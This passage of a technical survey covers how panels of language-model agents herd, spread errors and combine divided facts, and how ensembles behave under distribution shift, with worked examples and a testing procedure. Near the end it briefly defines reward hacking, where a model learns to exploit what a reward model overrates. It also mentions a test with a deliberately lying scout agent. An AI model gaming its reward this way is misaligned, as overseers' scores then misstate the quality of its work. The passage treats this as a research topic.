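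*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest herding experiment, adapted from a study of people in an online music market. Each agent saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each of 13 models, 1,440 agents did this without seeing other agents' choices. Another 16 groups of 720 agents saw how many recommendations each song already had. In eight of these groups, the most recommended songs also came first in the list.

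Seeing the counts changed which songs became popular, and groups of agents running the same model often ended up with different favorites. When agents saw only the counts, their recommendations moved about nine times as far from the independent ones, on a standard measure, as people's choices had in the original study. When the list was also sorted, they moved about four times as far. In the sorted lists, for all 13 models, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its popularity among independent agents did.

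Human groups also tended to correct themselves. In 15 of 16 groups, later choices were closer than earlier ones to what people chose independently. The language models did not consistently correct themselves.

Models that reason before answering herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level in sorted lists. The comparison with people is approximate, because people heard the songs and chose how many to try. The task also had no right answer, so Hashemi and colleagues measured how much agents influenced one another rather than how often they made mistakes. For a builder, the clearest lesson is that if agents answer in turn and see a running count, the first few answers can matter far more than the rest.

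An agent's confidence and biases also affect whether it follows others. *Herd Behavior* (2025) found that agents conform more when they are less confident in themselves than in their peers, and that the format in which they receive their peers' answers also affects conformity. In simulations with nine models, *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) found that each agent responded both to the majority and to its own built-in bias towards particular positions. Asking a group of identical agents to reach a consensus could therefore strengthen a bias they already share.

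### How errors spread in different designs

A builder who wants agents to communicate must also decide which agents see which others' answers. Kim, Gu and colleagues, most of them at Google, compared five designs on six kinds of task, including web research, financial analysis and programming. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave every design the same total reasoning budget of about 4,800 tokens per attempt.

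| Design | Tasks completed | Failures relative to one agent | Error amplification in the work log | Reasoning turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 | 7.2 |
| Independent agents, outputs joined together | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 | 11.4 |
| Agents that debate as equals | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 | 26.1 |
| Agents that report to an orchestrator | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 | 27.7 |
| Orchestrator and some direct contact | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 | 44.3 |

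The figure of 17.2 is not evidence against voting among independent agents, because the independent design joined the agents' outputs together without a vote or any comparison that could remove errors. The figure estimates the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on the tokens in the agents' logs, not the increase in failed tasks. The independent design failed 1.18 times as often as one agent, and the other three designs failed about as often as one agent.

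These averages combine tasks with very different results. An orchestrator raised the score on financial analysis from 34.9% to 63.1%, because agents could research filings, news and operations separately. It lowered the score from 56.8% to 28.2% on a Minecraft planning task in which each step depends on the last. Both results are mainly about teams, so they are only indirect evidence about panels.

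The types of error are more informative for panels. An agent working alone forgot or left out established information in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases. Using an orchestrator reduced this to 8.3% and debate reduced it to 11.2%, while the rate for a group of independent agents stayed at 24.1%. Kim, Gu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the orchestrator checking and combining the agents' work.

An orchestrator can also spread errors. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) treats a false claim like an infection, which agents pick up from their contacts at rate β and get rid of at rate δ. An error that starts small will grow if

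β × ρ > δ

where ρ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records who is connected to whom. For ten agents, ρ is 9 if everyone reads everyone and 3 if all contact goes through a hub. On connections alone, the hub looks safer. But in the paper's experiments, errors quickly took over groups with a hub and built up more slowly in decentralized ones, probably because agents readily accept what a hub sends them.

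The hubs may have been doing different jobs, which could explain why this result seems to contradict the Google-led study. A hub that checks each claim can stop an error before the other agents read it, but one that doesn't check passes the same error to every agent. A builder should test how often an agent catches planted mistakes before making it the hub.

### When each agent knows something different

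Voting on first answers fails badly when the decisive facts are spread across the agents. Suppose four agents must choose between two suppliers whose advantages are all equally important. All four agents know the same three advantages of supplier A, and each also knows a different advantage of supplier B. Each agent sees three reasons to choose A and one to choose B, so they vote 4–0 for A, even though together they know four reasons to choose B and only three to choose A.

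No combining rule can find the right answer from those four votes. Showing the agents one another's votes would only make them more confident in A. To reach the right answer, the agents have to share the facts behind their votes and give the new facts enough weight to change their answers.

Psychologists call this kind of problem a hidden profile, and most language models have handled it badly. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of four agents discussed choices such as whom to hire or which property to buy, and then voted. In 400 trials per model, groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly 100% of the time.

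*Assessing Collective Reasoning in Multi-Agent LLMs via Hidden Profile Tasks* (2025) reports a similar gap for 15 earlier models. Groups with the facts divided among their agents were right 30.1% of the time, while single agents with all the facts were right 80.7% of the time. Larger groups did worse. The result for Mythos 5 suggests that stronger models are getting better at combining divided facts, but even they did better when one agent had all the facts.

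Repeated averaging doesn't solve the problem either. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016) extends DeGroot's model to groups in which only some agents start with information. The final answer may reflect only a fraction of that information, even in networks where all the information would be used if every agent started with some.

Telling agents to trust one another more would help with hidden profiles but make them easier to mislead. Anthropic also tested agents that relied on reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still made about 85% of its decisions correctly, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Having agents pass on the source of each fact, so that others can check it, is safer than telling them to be more trusting or more sceptical.

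### Record first, then share

This evidence supports having every agent answer alone before it sees anything from the others. The builder should save each answer along with the facts and reasoning behind it. This adds almost no work, since a debate needs first answers anyway, and it lets the builder use the independent vote if discussion makes the answers worse. Answering alone doesn't guarantee independent errors, because identical agents often make the same choice without any contact. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents that started work at the same time gave their branch of the code exactly the same name.

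If the agents have different documents or search results, they should share the facts even when the first vote is unanimous, as the supplier example shows. If all the material fits in one prompt, it is simpler to give it all to every agent and have them answer independently. If the agents have the same information, the first vote is a good default, and any discussion can be limited to questions they disagree on.

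When agents discuss a question, they should see facts and reasoning, but not names or vote counts. They should also revise their answers at the same time, so that no one agent's answer steers the rest. If one agent runs the discussion, it should pass on minority arguments in full rather than only summarize the majority view.

A builder can then compare the first vote with the final vote on graded questions, although confirming a gain of one percentage point can again take thousands of questions. The discussion should also beat a vote among the same number of independent answers. A discussion that took 15 answers per question should be compared with a vote of 15 independent answers, not with the first vote of five.

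## Which distribution shifts an ensemble helps with

Averaging removes variance but not bias, so an ensemble performs well under a shift that scatters its members' answers but poorly under one that moves the right answer away from all of them. Most of the theory and evidence comes from image classifiers, which researchers have been testing under shift for longer than they have tested panels of language models.

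### How a shift changes bias and variance

Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, trained image classifiers on some styles of picture, such as photographs and clip art, and tested them on another, such as art. For M networks from the same training process, they write the expected squared error on the new pictures as

bias² + variance/M + covariance × (M − 1)/M

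This is Ueda and Nakano's formula, with every term now measured on the shifted data.

Correlation shift increases bias by an amount that depends on how far the right answers have moved. Suppose a household's correct benefit rises from £80 a week to £86, and models trained before the change still answer £80 on average. Their bias is £6 and their squared bias is 36, and averaging more of them doesn't reduce either. Ramé and colleagues prove that if networks had little bias on the original data, their squared bias on familiar inputs after the shift is roughly the average squared change in the right answers.

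Diversity shift mainly increases variance. Training examples constrain a network's answers to similar inputs but leave its answers to unfamiliar inputs much freer, so two training runs can agree on photographs and disagree on paintings. In a simplified case, the researchers derive

variance = c × (distance between training and test inputs)² + terms that depend only on the test inputs

where c is a positive constant set by the training data.

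These results rest on several assumptions:

- **Identically distributed runs.** Every network comes from the same random training process, so all of them have the same bias and variance.
- **Wide networks.** The variance formula treats the network as so wide that it behaves like a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose variance has an exact formula. It also assumes that the training examples are not very similar to one another.
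- **Weight averaging.** The researchers average the networks' internal weights to make one network, which approximates averaging the answers only if the weights are close together. Their full formula has an extra error term for this, which isn't needed when a panel averages answers.

A panel of language models doesn't satisfy all of these, and its answers also vary because of sampling, which the variance formula leaves out. The theory is a reasonable guide to which shifts a panel can withstand, but it can't predict the size of the gain.

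On five image datasets in which diversity shift dominates, averaging the predictions of 20 networks raised accuracy from 64.6% to 67.1%. The baseline was demanding because it was the best of 20 networks on validation data. Accuracy rose on every dataset, by 1.1 to 3.3 points.

Ramé and colleagues then tried a dataset of colored digits, in which color predicts the right label during training but can predict the wrong one in the test. With the colors reversed, a single network was right only about 10% of the time. Averaging the weights of all the networks did worse on this dataset than a single network.

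### Two shifts that look the same to a single model

Suppose five members have a squared bias of 4 on ordinary data, a variance of 10 and a correlation of 0.3 between any two members' answers. One kind of shift quadruples the variance, and another raises the squared bias to 34. (The name "correlation shift" refers to the relation between inputs and right answers, not to the correlation between members.)

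| | Squared bias | Variance | Correlation between members | Error of one member | Error of five averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 4 | 10 | 0.3 | 14 | 8.4 |
| Diversity shift | 4 | 40 | 0.3 | 44 | 21.6 |
| Correlation shift | 34 | 10 | 0.3 | 44 | 38.4 |
| Diversity shift that also raises the correlation | 4 | 40 | 0.8 | 44 | 37.6 |

A single model's error rises from 14 to 44 in all three cases. The ensemble halves that error under the plain diversity shift, but under the correlation shift it lowers it by only 5.6, the same reduction as on ordinary data.

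The last row shows how an ensemble can also fail under a diversity shift. Members' answers become more correlated if the members share a random ingredient that matters more on unusual inputs. For example, networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model might share a quirk that rarely affects their answers on photographs but often does on paintings. A builder who measured the correlation on ordinary data would expect an error of 21.6 but get 37.6.

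The contrast between the two shifts can be even larger when agents vote. Suppose five agents answer two-choice questions, and each is independently right 90% of the time. Their majority is right 99.1% of the time. If an unfamiliar dialect lowers each agent's accuracy to 70%, the majority is still right 83.7% of the time. But if a rule change makes their usual answer wrong, and each agent is right only 10% of the time, the majority is right 0.9% of the time.

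Extra members also reduce the error more when the variance is larger. In the example, going from five members to ten reduces the error by 0.7 on ordinary data and by 2.8 under the plain diversity shift. A builder who stops adding members when the gain on ordinary data becomes negligible may therefore stop too early.

*Ensembles of Random Partition-Based Models under Covariate Shift* (Clemens-Sewall and O'Reilly, 2026) proves a sharper version of this for relatives of the random forest. Each member divides the range of inputs into random cells, and the ensemble averages the labels of the training examples that share a cell with the test input. In the paper's example, test inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while the density of training inputs is proportional to x^α, so few of them are near 0. With α = 2, only 0.1% of the training inputs are below 0.1, compared with 10% of the test inputs.

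With α members or fewer, the quantity that bounds the variance is infinite. With at least α + 2 members, the error is guaranteed to fall as quickly with more training data as the best possible method allows. A shift with α = 2 therefore needs four members for this guarantee, and one with α = 8 needs ten. These thresholds don't carry over to language models, but more severe shifts probably create more variance there too, and so need more members.

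### What changes in a pool of unlike models

Models from different developers are trained differently, so each has its own bias, and opposite biases can cancel. If the right answer changes but the models' answers don't, combining them still reduces squared bias by the same amount. Suppose the correct benefit is £80, and two models answer £84 and £78 on average. Their squared biases average 10, while the squared bias of their mean, £81, is 1, so combining them reduces squared bias by 9. If the correct benefit rises to £90 and both models' average answers stay the same, their squared biases average 90 and the squared bias of their mean is 81. The reduction is still 9, but it is now only 10% of the models' average squared bias, down from 90% before the change.

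The same argument applies to the whole squared error, because averaging reduces it by an amount equal to the spread of the answers. In a pure correlation shift, the inputs look the same as before, so the models give the same answers with the same spread. Averaging therefore reduces the error by the same amount as before, even though the error has grown.

Adding a different model can help more if it has different information or relies on different features. Some correlation shifts change how only one feature, such as the color of a digit, relates to the label, and a model that ignores that feature keeps its accuracy. Under a diversity shift, models with different training data may also make errors on different inputs, so more of their errors can cancel. Neither benefit is certain, since models from different companies can learn the same shortcut.

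### When the new inputs have no precedent

In Ramé and colleagues' analysis, diversity shift adds to bias as well as variance when the test includes inputs unlike anything in the training data. They call this support mismatch. Every network has to extrapolate to those inputs, and networks of the same design may all extrapolate in the same wrong way.

In *Exactness at Inference* (2026), an ensemble of ordinary neural networks learned a function that depends only on distance from a center, then had to predict its values at distances outside the training range. The function curves, but all the networks continued in nearly straight lines in the same direction, so they agreed closely and were badly wrong. Another ensemble used networks that calculated the distance exactly and learned only the curve. This built-in structure helped only with the kind of shift it covered. The ensemble stayed accurate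 at new angles, but at new distances its error was 4.88, about twice the ordinary ensemble's 2.42.

With support mismatch, it can be impossible to say which kind of shift has occurred. Suppose the government creates a new benefit after the models' training. The questions about it are new, which suggests a diversity shift. Ruling out a correlation shift would require comparing the right answers with earlier ones, which don't exist. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual definition of correlation shift fails in such cases, and proposes a replacement that researchers can estimate from data. For a builder, it is more useful to ask whether anything in the agents' training or tools could lead them to the right answer.

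### Accuracy and calibration as images get worse

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues ran the best-known early test of ensembles under shift. They distorted test images in 16 ways, including blur, each at five levels of severity. The right label stayed the same, so these were diversity shifts. They compared ensembles of ten networks with single networks and several other methods on accuracy and calibration. A well-calibrated classifier is right about, for example, 80% of the images it labels with 80% confidence.

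Accuracy and calibration got worse for every method as the distortion increased. Ensembles were the most accurate on distorted images and the best calibrated at the more severe levels. Enlarging the ensemble to 50 networks helped a little more, but five networks gave most of the gain.

The experiments also tested temperature scaling, which adjusts a network's confidence to match its accuracy on validation images. It worked well on ordinary and slightly distorted images, but its calibration error rose sharply under heavy distortion. A builder who weights agents by confidence could have the same problem if the weights were tuned on ordinary questions.

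Newer networks start from higher accuracy but still lose much of it. In *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (2025), an ordinary ensemble's accuracy on distorted images fell from 73.1% at the mildest level to 36.0% at the most severe. Its average accuracy, 57.1%, was the highest of the methods compared. A more efficient kind of ensemble, built by removing different parts of a network, averaged 56.5% and was slightly more accurate at the two most severe levels.

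Training an ensemble's members differently can improve its calibration without improving its accuracy. *ST-LoRA* (2026) compared ensembles of models that label the parts of farm images. When the images were distorted, ensembles whose members had each trained on images altered in a different way were substantially better calibrated but less accurate than conventional ensembles, whose members had all trained in the same way. The better choice depends on whether people will use the labels or the confidence attached to them.

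### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"Ensembles are robust to distribution shift" can mean that an ensemble is more accurate than its members on shifted data, that it loses less accuracy than they do, or that it has effective robustness, which is accuracy on shifted data beyond what its accuracy on ordinary data predicts. To measure effective robustness, researchers plot many single models' accuracy on shifted data against their accuracy on ordinary data and fit a line. A system above the line has effective robustness.

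Suppose single models that score 80% on ordinary data score 60% on shifted data, and those that score 90% score 75%. An ensemble of the 80% models scores 86% on ordinary data and 69% on shifted data. Under the shift, it is 9 points more accurate than its members, and its accuracy drops by 17 points, compared with 20 for theirs. But a line through the single-model scores also gives 69% for any model that scores 86% on ordinary data, so the ensemble has no effective robustness.

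The results from Ovadia and colleagues support the claim about higher accuracy. There is also some evidence that an ensemble's accuracy drops less under shift. Clemens-Sewall and O'Reilly cite a comparison on many two-dimensional datasets in which random forests consistently lost less accuracy under diversity shift than single models did. The worked example suggests that whether the drop is smaller depends on the shift. Under the plain diversity shift, the error rises by 30 for one member and by 13.2 for the ensemble, but under the correlation shift it rises by 30 for both.

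Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested ensembles for effective robustness and found none. They used 137 single networks trained on CIFAR10, a set of small images, 78 trained on the larger ImageNet, and ensembles of four networks. The shifted tests included newly collected images of the same categories and distorted images. Accuracy on ordinary data predicted accuracy on the shifted tests in the same way for ensembles as for single networks. After adjusting for performance on ordinary data, the researchers also found that ensembles had no advantage in calibration or on two measures of the quality of their probabilities.

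Ensembles that mixed different network designs had no effective robustness either. To build them, Abe and colleagues grouped the networks by accuracy and drew four at random from each group.

In another test, one larger network matched an ensemble of four smaller ones. Both had a squared-error score (lower is better) of 0.084 on ordinary images and 0.210 on shifted ones. The larger network and the ensemble also tended to improve on a single small network for the same images. The correlation between their improvements was 0.81 on ordinary images and 0.76 on shifted ones.

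The worked example shows how this can happen. A larger network with a squared bias of 4 and a variance of 4.4 would have the same ordinary error as the five-member ensemble, 8.4. If the diversity shift quadrupled its variance too, its error would rise to 4 + 17.6 = 21.6, again the same as the ensemble's. The errors match because the larger network starts with the same variance that the ensemble reaches by averaging.

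Ovadia and colleagues made each layer of their networks larger by doubling the number of filters, and found no improvement in accuracy or calibration under medium or heavy distortion. This does not contradict Abe and colleagues' result if the extra filters did little for accuracy on ordinary images. Abe and colleagues used a larger network that performed as well as the ensemble, and Ovadia and colleagues did not match their networks this way.

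For a builder, the lack of effective robustness matters most when a stronger single model is available. If that model matches the panel on ordinary questions, these results suggest it will do about as well on shifted ones, so the choice can depend on cost. If no such model is available, the panel's higher accuracy on shifted questions is still useful, even though its accuracy on ordinary questions predicts it. Abe and colleagues also note that training one network to match an ensemble isn't always easy. They studied large neural networks that classify images, so their conclusion may not hold for random forests, and panels of language models need to be tested separately.

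### Combining a standard model with a robust one

An ensemble can do better under a distribution shift if one member already handles that shift well. In *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022) combined a standard model with a robust one, which is trained to avoid relying on patterns that may not hold in new data. Robust models are usually less accurate on ordinary data as a result.

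The procedure has two steps and requires no shifted data:

1. Adjust each model's confidence until its average confidence equals its accuracy on ordinary validation data.
2. Average the two models' probabilities and choose the most probable answer.

The adjustment prevents an overconfident model from dominating the average. Kumar and colleagues tested the method on 11 natural shifts, such as changes in geography or visual style.

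| | Ordinary data | Shifted data | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 88.7% | 65.2% | 23.5 points |
| Robust model | 86.8% | 72.3% | 14.5 points |
| Calibrated ensemble | 90.3% | 74.5% | 15.8 points |

The ensemble was the most accurate model on both ordinary and shifted data, but its accuracy dropped slightly more between the two than the robust model's did. Judging robustness by the size of the drop would therefore favor the robust model, even though it was less accurate on both. The ensemble also gained 9.3 points over the standard model on shifted data, compared with only 1.6 points on ordinary data. This looks like effective robustness, although confirming it would require fitting a line through the results of many single models. If it is effective robustness, most of it probably came from the robust member, which was already 7.1 points more accurate than the standard model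 on shifted data.

The method depends on the standard model having low confidence when the features it relies on are missing. In one dataset, the training images of bears show black bears and sloth bears, and the test images show brown bears and polar bears. A standard model may have learned to rely on a sloth bear's shaggy mane, which the test images lack. If it gives each of two possible answers a probability of 0.5, and the robust model gives the right answer 0.8, the average for the right answer is 0.65 and the ensemble is correct.

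A clue that now points to the wrong answer hurts the ensemble more. If the standard model gives the right answer a probability of only 0.05, the average is 0.425 and the ensemble is wrong. Kumar and colleagues found this limit on three artificial shifts that reversed misleading clues. The ensemble's accuracy was between those of its two members, so the robust model alone would have been the better choice.

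The housing assistant could have the same problem if it averaged an outdated model with one that looks up the current savings limit, because nothing in the questions would make the outdated model less confident.

### Whether disagreement reveals a shift

A builder can measure how much members disagree without knowing the right answers, so disagreement would be a useful warning if it rose whenever a shift made the members less accurate. Under a diversity shift, it often does. Abe and colleagues found that members disagreed more on shifted images than on ordinary ones, but no more than the members' own uncertainty predicted, so a single network's confidence would have given much the same warning.

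Under a correlation shift, disagreement among an ensemble's members can fail completely. In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) tested an ensemble of three models that predict what happens when a simulated robot pushes a block. They changed either the lighting, which doesn't affect how the block moves, or the floor, which they made slippery so that the block kept sliding.

| | Error in the block's predicted position | Disagreement between members |
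|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | 2.79 times as large | 0.77 times as large |
| Changed lighting | No change in the physics | 1.13 times as large |

An alarm set to go off on 5% of ordinary runs went off on only 2% of runs with the slippery floor. In familiar conditions, the ensemble's disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the error one step ahead. It indicated which situations were difficult, but not that the physics had changed.

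Khan and Šiljak found that the models failed because they had learned to ignore the block's recent motion. All the training data came from a floor with the same friction, so the models could predict well without that information. Removing it from their inputs changed their error by at most a few percent, even on the slippery floor, where it would have been most useful. Khan and Šiljak argue that a more varied ensemble wouldn't help if all its members ignored the same evidence. Comparing each prediction with what happened next did reveal the change in friction, because the prediction error roughly doubled.

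The experiment used only three members and a single simulated task, and the members had received about 5% of the training steps of the published model they were based on. The published model ignored the motion too, so the short training doesn't explain that part of the result. The algebra also supports the broader conclusion, because a change in the right answers alone doesn't affect the spread of the members' answers.

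Disagreement is also a poor guide to how to combine the members after a shift. In *When Does Dynamic Ensembling Pay Off?*, Zhou and Lin (2026) studied pools of five different kinds of models, including a random forest and a neural network, that predicted numerical values. They asked when the models' weights should vary across regions of the input space. For a language-model panel, the regions might be topics or dialects.

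Their method groups 512 examples from the shifted data into eight regions. Using 205 of these examples with known answers, it repeatedly fits both kinds of weights to four-fifths of them and compares the errors on the rest. Across 12 shifts, the estimated benefit of regional weights predicted the actual benefit on new data almost perfectly, while simpler measures did much worse.

| Measure | Rank correlation with the actual benefit |
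|---|---|
| Estimated benefit on held-out examples | 0.98 |
| How much the shift raised the error | 0.66 |
| Estimated benefit on the examples used for fitting | 0.36 |
| Disagreement between models | 0.02 |

The correlation for the held-out estimate fell to 0.83, which is still strong, when Zhou and Lin added four more shifts. These figures are about choosing between two ways of weighting a pool, so they don't show when the pool will beat its best member. In simulations, regional weights helped only if the shift affected some regions more than others and different models were accurate in different regions. The benefit appeared somewhere between 128 and 256 labelled examples.

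Regional weights can also fail badly. In one case, they would have made the error more than 30 times as large as with fixed weights. Zhou and Lin therefore added a final check on a separate set of labelled examples, and used a more flexible rule only if it did clearly better on those examples. In 12 new runs, this procedure never did worse than fixed weights. It chose the flexible rule twice, reducing the error by 11% and 16%, and rejected the rule that would have failed.

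## Testing a panel of agents on shifted inputs

Most evidence about ensembles under distribution shift comes from image classifiers, so a builder who expects the inputs to change should test the panel of agents directly. The test should measure the panel's accuracy on shifted questions and the drop from its accuracy on unshifted ones.

### A test procedure

1. Write down what is likely to change, and whether the right answers will change with it. The housing assistant needs one test for claimants who write in Scots and another for a new savings limit.
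2. Build a set of ordinary questions and a set of shifted ones. If possible, write each question in both forms, so that a difference in scores can't come from one set being harder.
3. Choose the agents, the combining rule, any weights and the best single model on ordinary questions, and leave those questions out of the test. Tuning on shifted questions shows only how the panel copes with a shift that someone prepared it for.
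4. Match the budgets. If the panel uses five calls, let the single model vote over five samples or spend the same number of tokens on longer reasoning.
5. Report accuracy, error correlation and the co-failure rate on both sets, and each system's drop in accuracy, all with intervals.

The test should also include a single model that is about as accurate as the panel on ordinary questions, if one is available. Comparing the two on shifted questions shows whether the panel has any effective robustness.

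When new users ask about different things, a builder can't use matched questions but can split past prompts by date, region or type of user. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, did this with WildChat, a collection of real prompts to OpenAI's models. They grouped users by when they first appeared and how often they wrote, then fine-tuned small open models on one group's prompts and tested them on another's. On average, these models lost 88% of comparisons with models trained on the test group's own prompts, according to a GPT-4o judge. The 88% is a loss rate against those other models, not a drop in accuracy, and the study didn't test panels.

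The MAUVE score, which approaches 0 as two sets of text diverge, averaged 0.54 between prompts from different time periods and 0.05 between prompts from different regions. Computing the score between two random halves of the ordinary prompts gives a baseline for no shift.

If the sets are unmatched, the drop partly reflects differences in their difficulty. Comparing the panel with the single model is still sound because both answer the same questions.

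### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to compare a panel of five different models with a baseline that takes a vote over five samples from the best single model. Both answer the same 1,000 questions in standard English and in Scots.

| | Standard English | Scots | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's accuracy | 90.0% | 82.0% | −8.0 points (−10.1 to −5.9) |
| Single model's accuracy | 86.0% | 78.0% | −8.0 points (−10.3 to −5.7) |
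| Panel's lead (95% interval) | 4.0 points (2.1 to 5.9) | 4.0 points (1.7 to 6.3) | 0.0 points (−2.5 to 2.5) |
| Panel's average error correlation | 0.35 | 0.40 | +0.05 (−0.01 to 0.11) |
| Panel's co-failure rate | 2.0% | 5.0% | +3.0 points (1.8 to 4.2) |

The intervals are paired, which means that they use the differences on individual questions. If only the panel is right on b questions and only the single model is right on c of them, out of n, the standard error of the panel's lead is

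√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

On the Scots questions, b is 90 and c is 50, which gives a standard error of 1.2 points. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate.

A builder can compare the drops by measuring how the panel's lead changes from one version of each question to the other. Here the lead shrinks on 84 questions and grows on 84, so the average change is zero, with a standard error of 1.3 points. There is no such simple formula for the change in error correlation, so the builder can draw 1,000 questions at random with replacement, keeping both versions of each question and every agent's answers together, and recalculate the change. Repeating this a few thousand times and taking the middle 95% of the results gives a 95% interval.

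This panel is more accurate on both sets, so it may be worth using. But there is no evidence that its accuracy drops less on the dialect than the single model's does. The two drops could still differ by up to 2.5 points in either direction, and narrowing that margin to 1 point would take about 6,500 questions.

The co-failure rate helps explain the panel's drop in accuracy. The panel makes 80 more mistakes in Scots than in standard English, and the number of questions that every agent misses rises by 30. Voting can't fix those 30, so fixing them would require a better model or a translation step. At least one agent is right on the other 50, and a different combining rule might recover some of them.

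### Noisy wording

Alavi, Yeltay and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of voting on perturbed inputs in *More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists*. They took problems from four mathematics tests and added random punctuation, keyboard typos aimed at important words, or misspellings collected from Wikipedia's edit history. Each of six open models, ranging from 4 to 14 billion parameters, answered every problem 25 times. Each panel combined answers from a single model by vote.

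| Input | One sample | Vote of ten | Gap to clean, one sample | Gap to clean, vote of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 68.8% | 78.9% | | |
| Keyboard typos | 66.9% | 76.3% | 1.9 points | 2.6 points |
| Heavy punctuation | 65.2% | 74.7% | 3.6 points | 4.2 points |
| Wikipedia misspellings | 60.6% | 70.2% | 8.2 points | 8.7 points |

Voting raised accuracy by about 10 points on every kind of input, so it was as useful on misspelled problems as on clean ones. It didn't close the gap between them. (The paper's averages for 20 samples suggest some narrowing, but three entries for one model exactly match entries for other models, so they are probably copying errors.)

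The averages also obscure differences between models. On grade-school problems, voting widened the gap caused by misspellings from 16.6 to 21.8 points for Llama-3.1-8B but narrowed it from 24.6 to 21.4 points for Qwen3-4B.

Alavi and colleagues suggest that noise pushes the samples towards the same wrong answer, which a vote then repeats. That probably happens on some problems, but the samples must still have varied a good deal on noisy inputs, because voting gained 10 points. A simpler reading is that misspellings mostly added bias, meaning misreadings that one model makes every time, and left the amount of error that voting can remove about the same.

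Some misspellings also make the question itself unclear. In one problem about a woman who sells her ducks' eggs, the replacements turned "with four" into "Width four", and the model didn't subtract the four eggs she uses for muffins. A human reader might misread this too. Correcting the spelling before giving the agents the question would address this with less compute than adding samples.

The paper's other measure, the attack success rate, is the share of problems a system answers correctly without noise but gets wrong once noise is added. It stayed fairly stable as the number of samples grew. It is hard to interpret for a single sample, because a model that is right 70% of the time will often get a problem right once and wrong on a second try, even without noise. Calculating the same rate between two runs on clean inputs would provide a baseline for comparison.

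### A different mix of questions

Sometimes the questions stay the same but the hard ones become more common. If the failure rate within each category doesn't change, a builder can predict the new overall rate without running another test:

overall failure rate = Σ (share of category k) × (failure rate in category k)

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, November 2026), a software reliability study, uses this formula. Three models read the European Chemicals Agency's pages on nine substances and listed the official hazard statements. Each model read each page ten times. A majority vote kept every statement that at least two of the three models reported. No model failed on the two substances with only one hazard statement. The table shows the failure rates on the seven harder ones and what they imply for two mixes of questions.

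| | Failures on harder substances | Overall rate if 20% are harder | Overall rate if 80% are harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 70 | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 7 of 69 | 2.0% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 70 | 8.6% | 34.3% |
| Vote of the three | 1 of 70 | 0.3% | 1.1% |

Counted by substance, GPT-5-mini failed on none of the seven, Gemini on one and Qwen on three. The vote did better than the weakest member but not better than the best one. The evidence can't establish a difference between those two members, though, because repeated readings of one page are not independent tests.

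The vote did so well because Gemini and Qwen never failed in the same run. If their errors had been independent, they would have failed together in about three runs. But Tunctürk and colleagues point out that if one model fails on one of seven substances and another fails on three, their failures will fall on different substances by chance four times in seven. A larger set could easily include a substance on which both models fail.

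The single failed vote had a mundane cause. A server error removed Gemini's answer, so the remaining two models had to agree, and one of them had left out a statement. This is a reason to test the software around the panel as well as the agents. If the combining step itself fails with probability v, and the agents' answers would lead the vote astray with probability f, the panel fails with probability

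v + (1 − v)f

which can't go below v however many agents there are. In the researchers' model, a combining step that failed 5% of the time would erase most of the vote's advantage over the middle agent.

Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin (2026) ran larger tests of a changing mix of inputs in *Robust Satisficing Ensemble*. They combined eight open language models, from Phi-3.5 mini to Mistral-Small-24B, on tasks with a fixed list of answers. In one task, the models sorted questions into six types, such as questions about people or places. They gradually raised the share of whichever type was hardest for the models, until the test contained only that type. On that final test, a majority vote scored 60.8%.

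Their own method learns weights that allow for such changes. The builder sets an acceptable error τ for the ordinary mix, and the method looks for weights that make κ as small as possible in

error on a new mix ≤ τ + κ × (distance between the new mix and the ordinary one)

Here κ measures how quickly the guarantee weakens as the mix changes. Finding the weights requires labelled ordinary data and the models' probabilities for each answer, but no shifted data. These weights gave 72.0% accuracy on the hardest type, compared with 67.1% for weights that minimize the average error on ordinary data.

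The weighted panel had a smaller advantage over the best single model, scoring 74.1% against 71.3% averaged over all the mixes, and 40.3% against 39.9% on movie reviews with five levels of sentiment. In the movie-review test, a larger τ improved accuracy when the shift was severe but lowered it when there was no shift.

When the mix of inputs changes, the best model can change too, so a builder may not know in advance which one to use. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) recommends voting when the best model can't be identified beforehand. Its eleven-model vote didn't always match the best model but was a reasonable substitute. However, the paper didn't test a shift in inputs.

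### Optimization pressure

A panel that scores other systems' work faces a shift that those systems create. Reward models, which developers train to predict which replies people prefer, face the same problem. As a language model learns to produce high-scoring replies, it favours whatever the reward model overrates, and its replies can become unlike anything in the reward model's training data. Researchers call this reward hacking.

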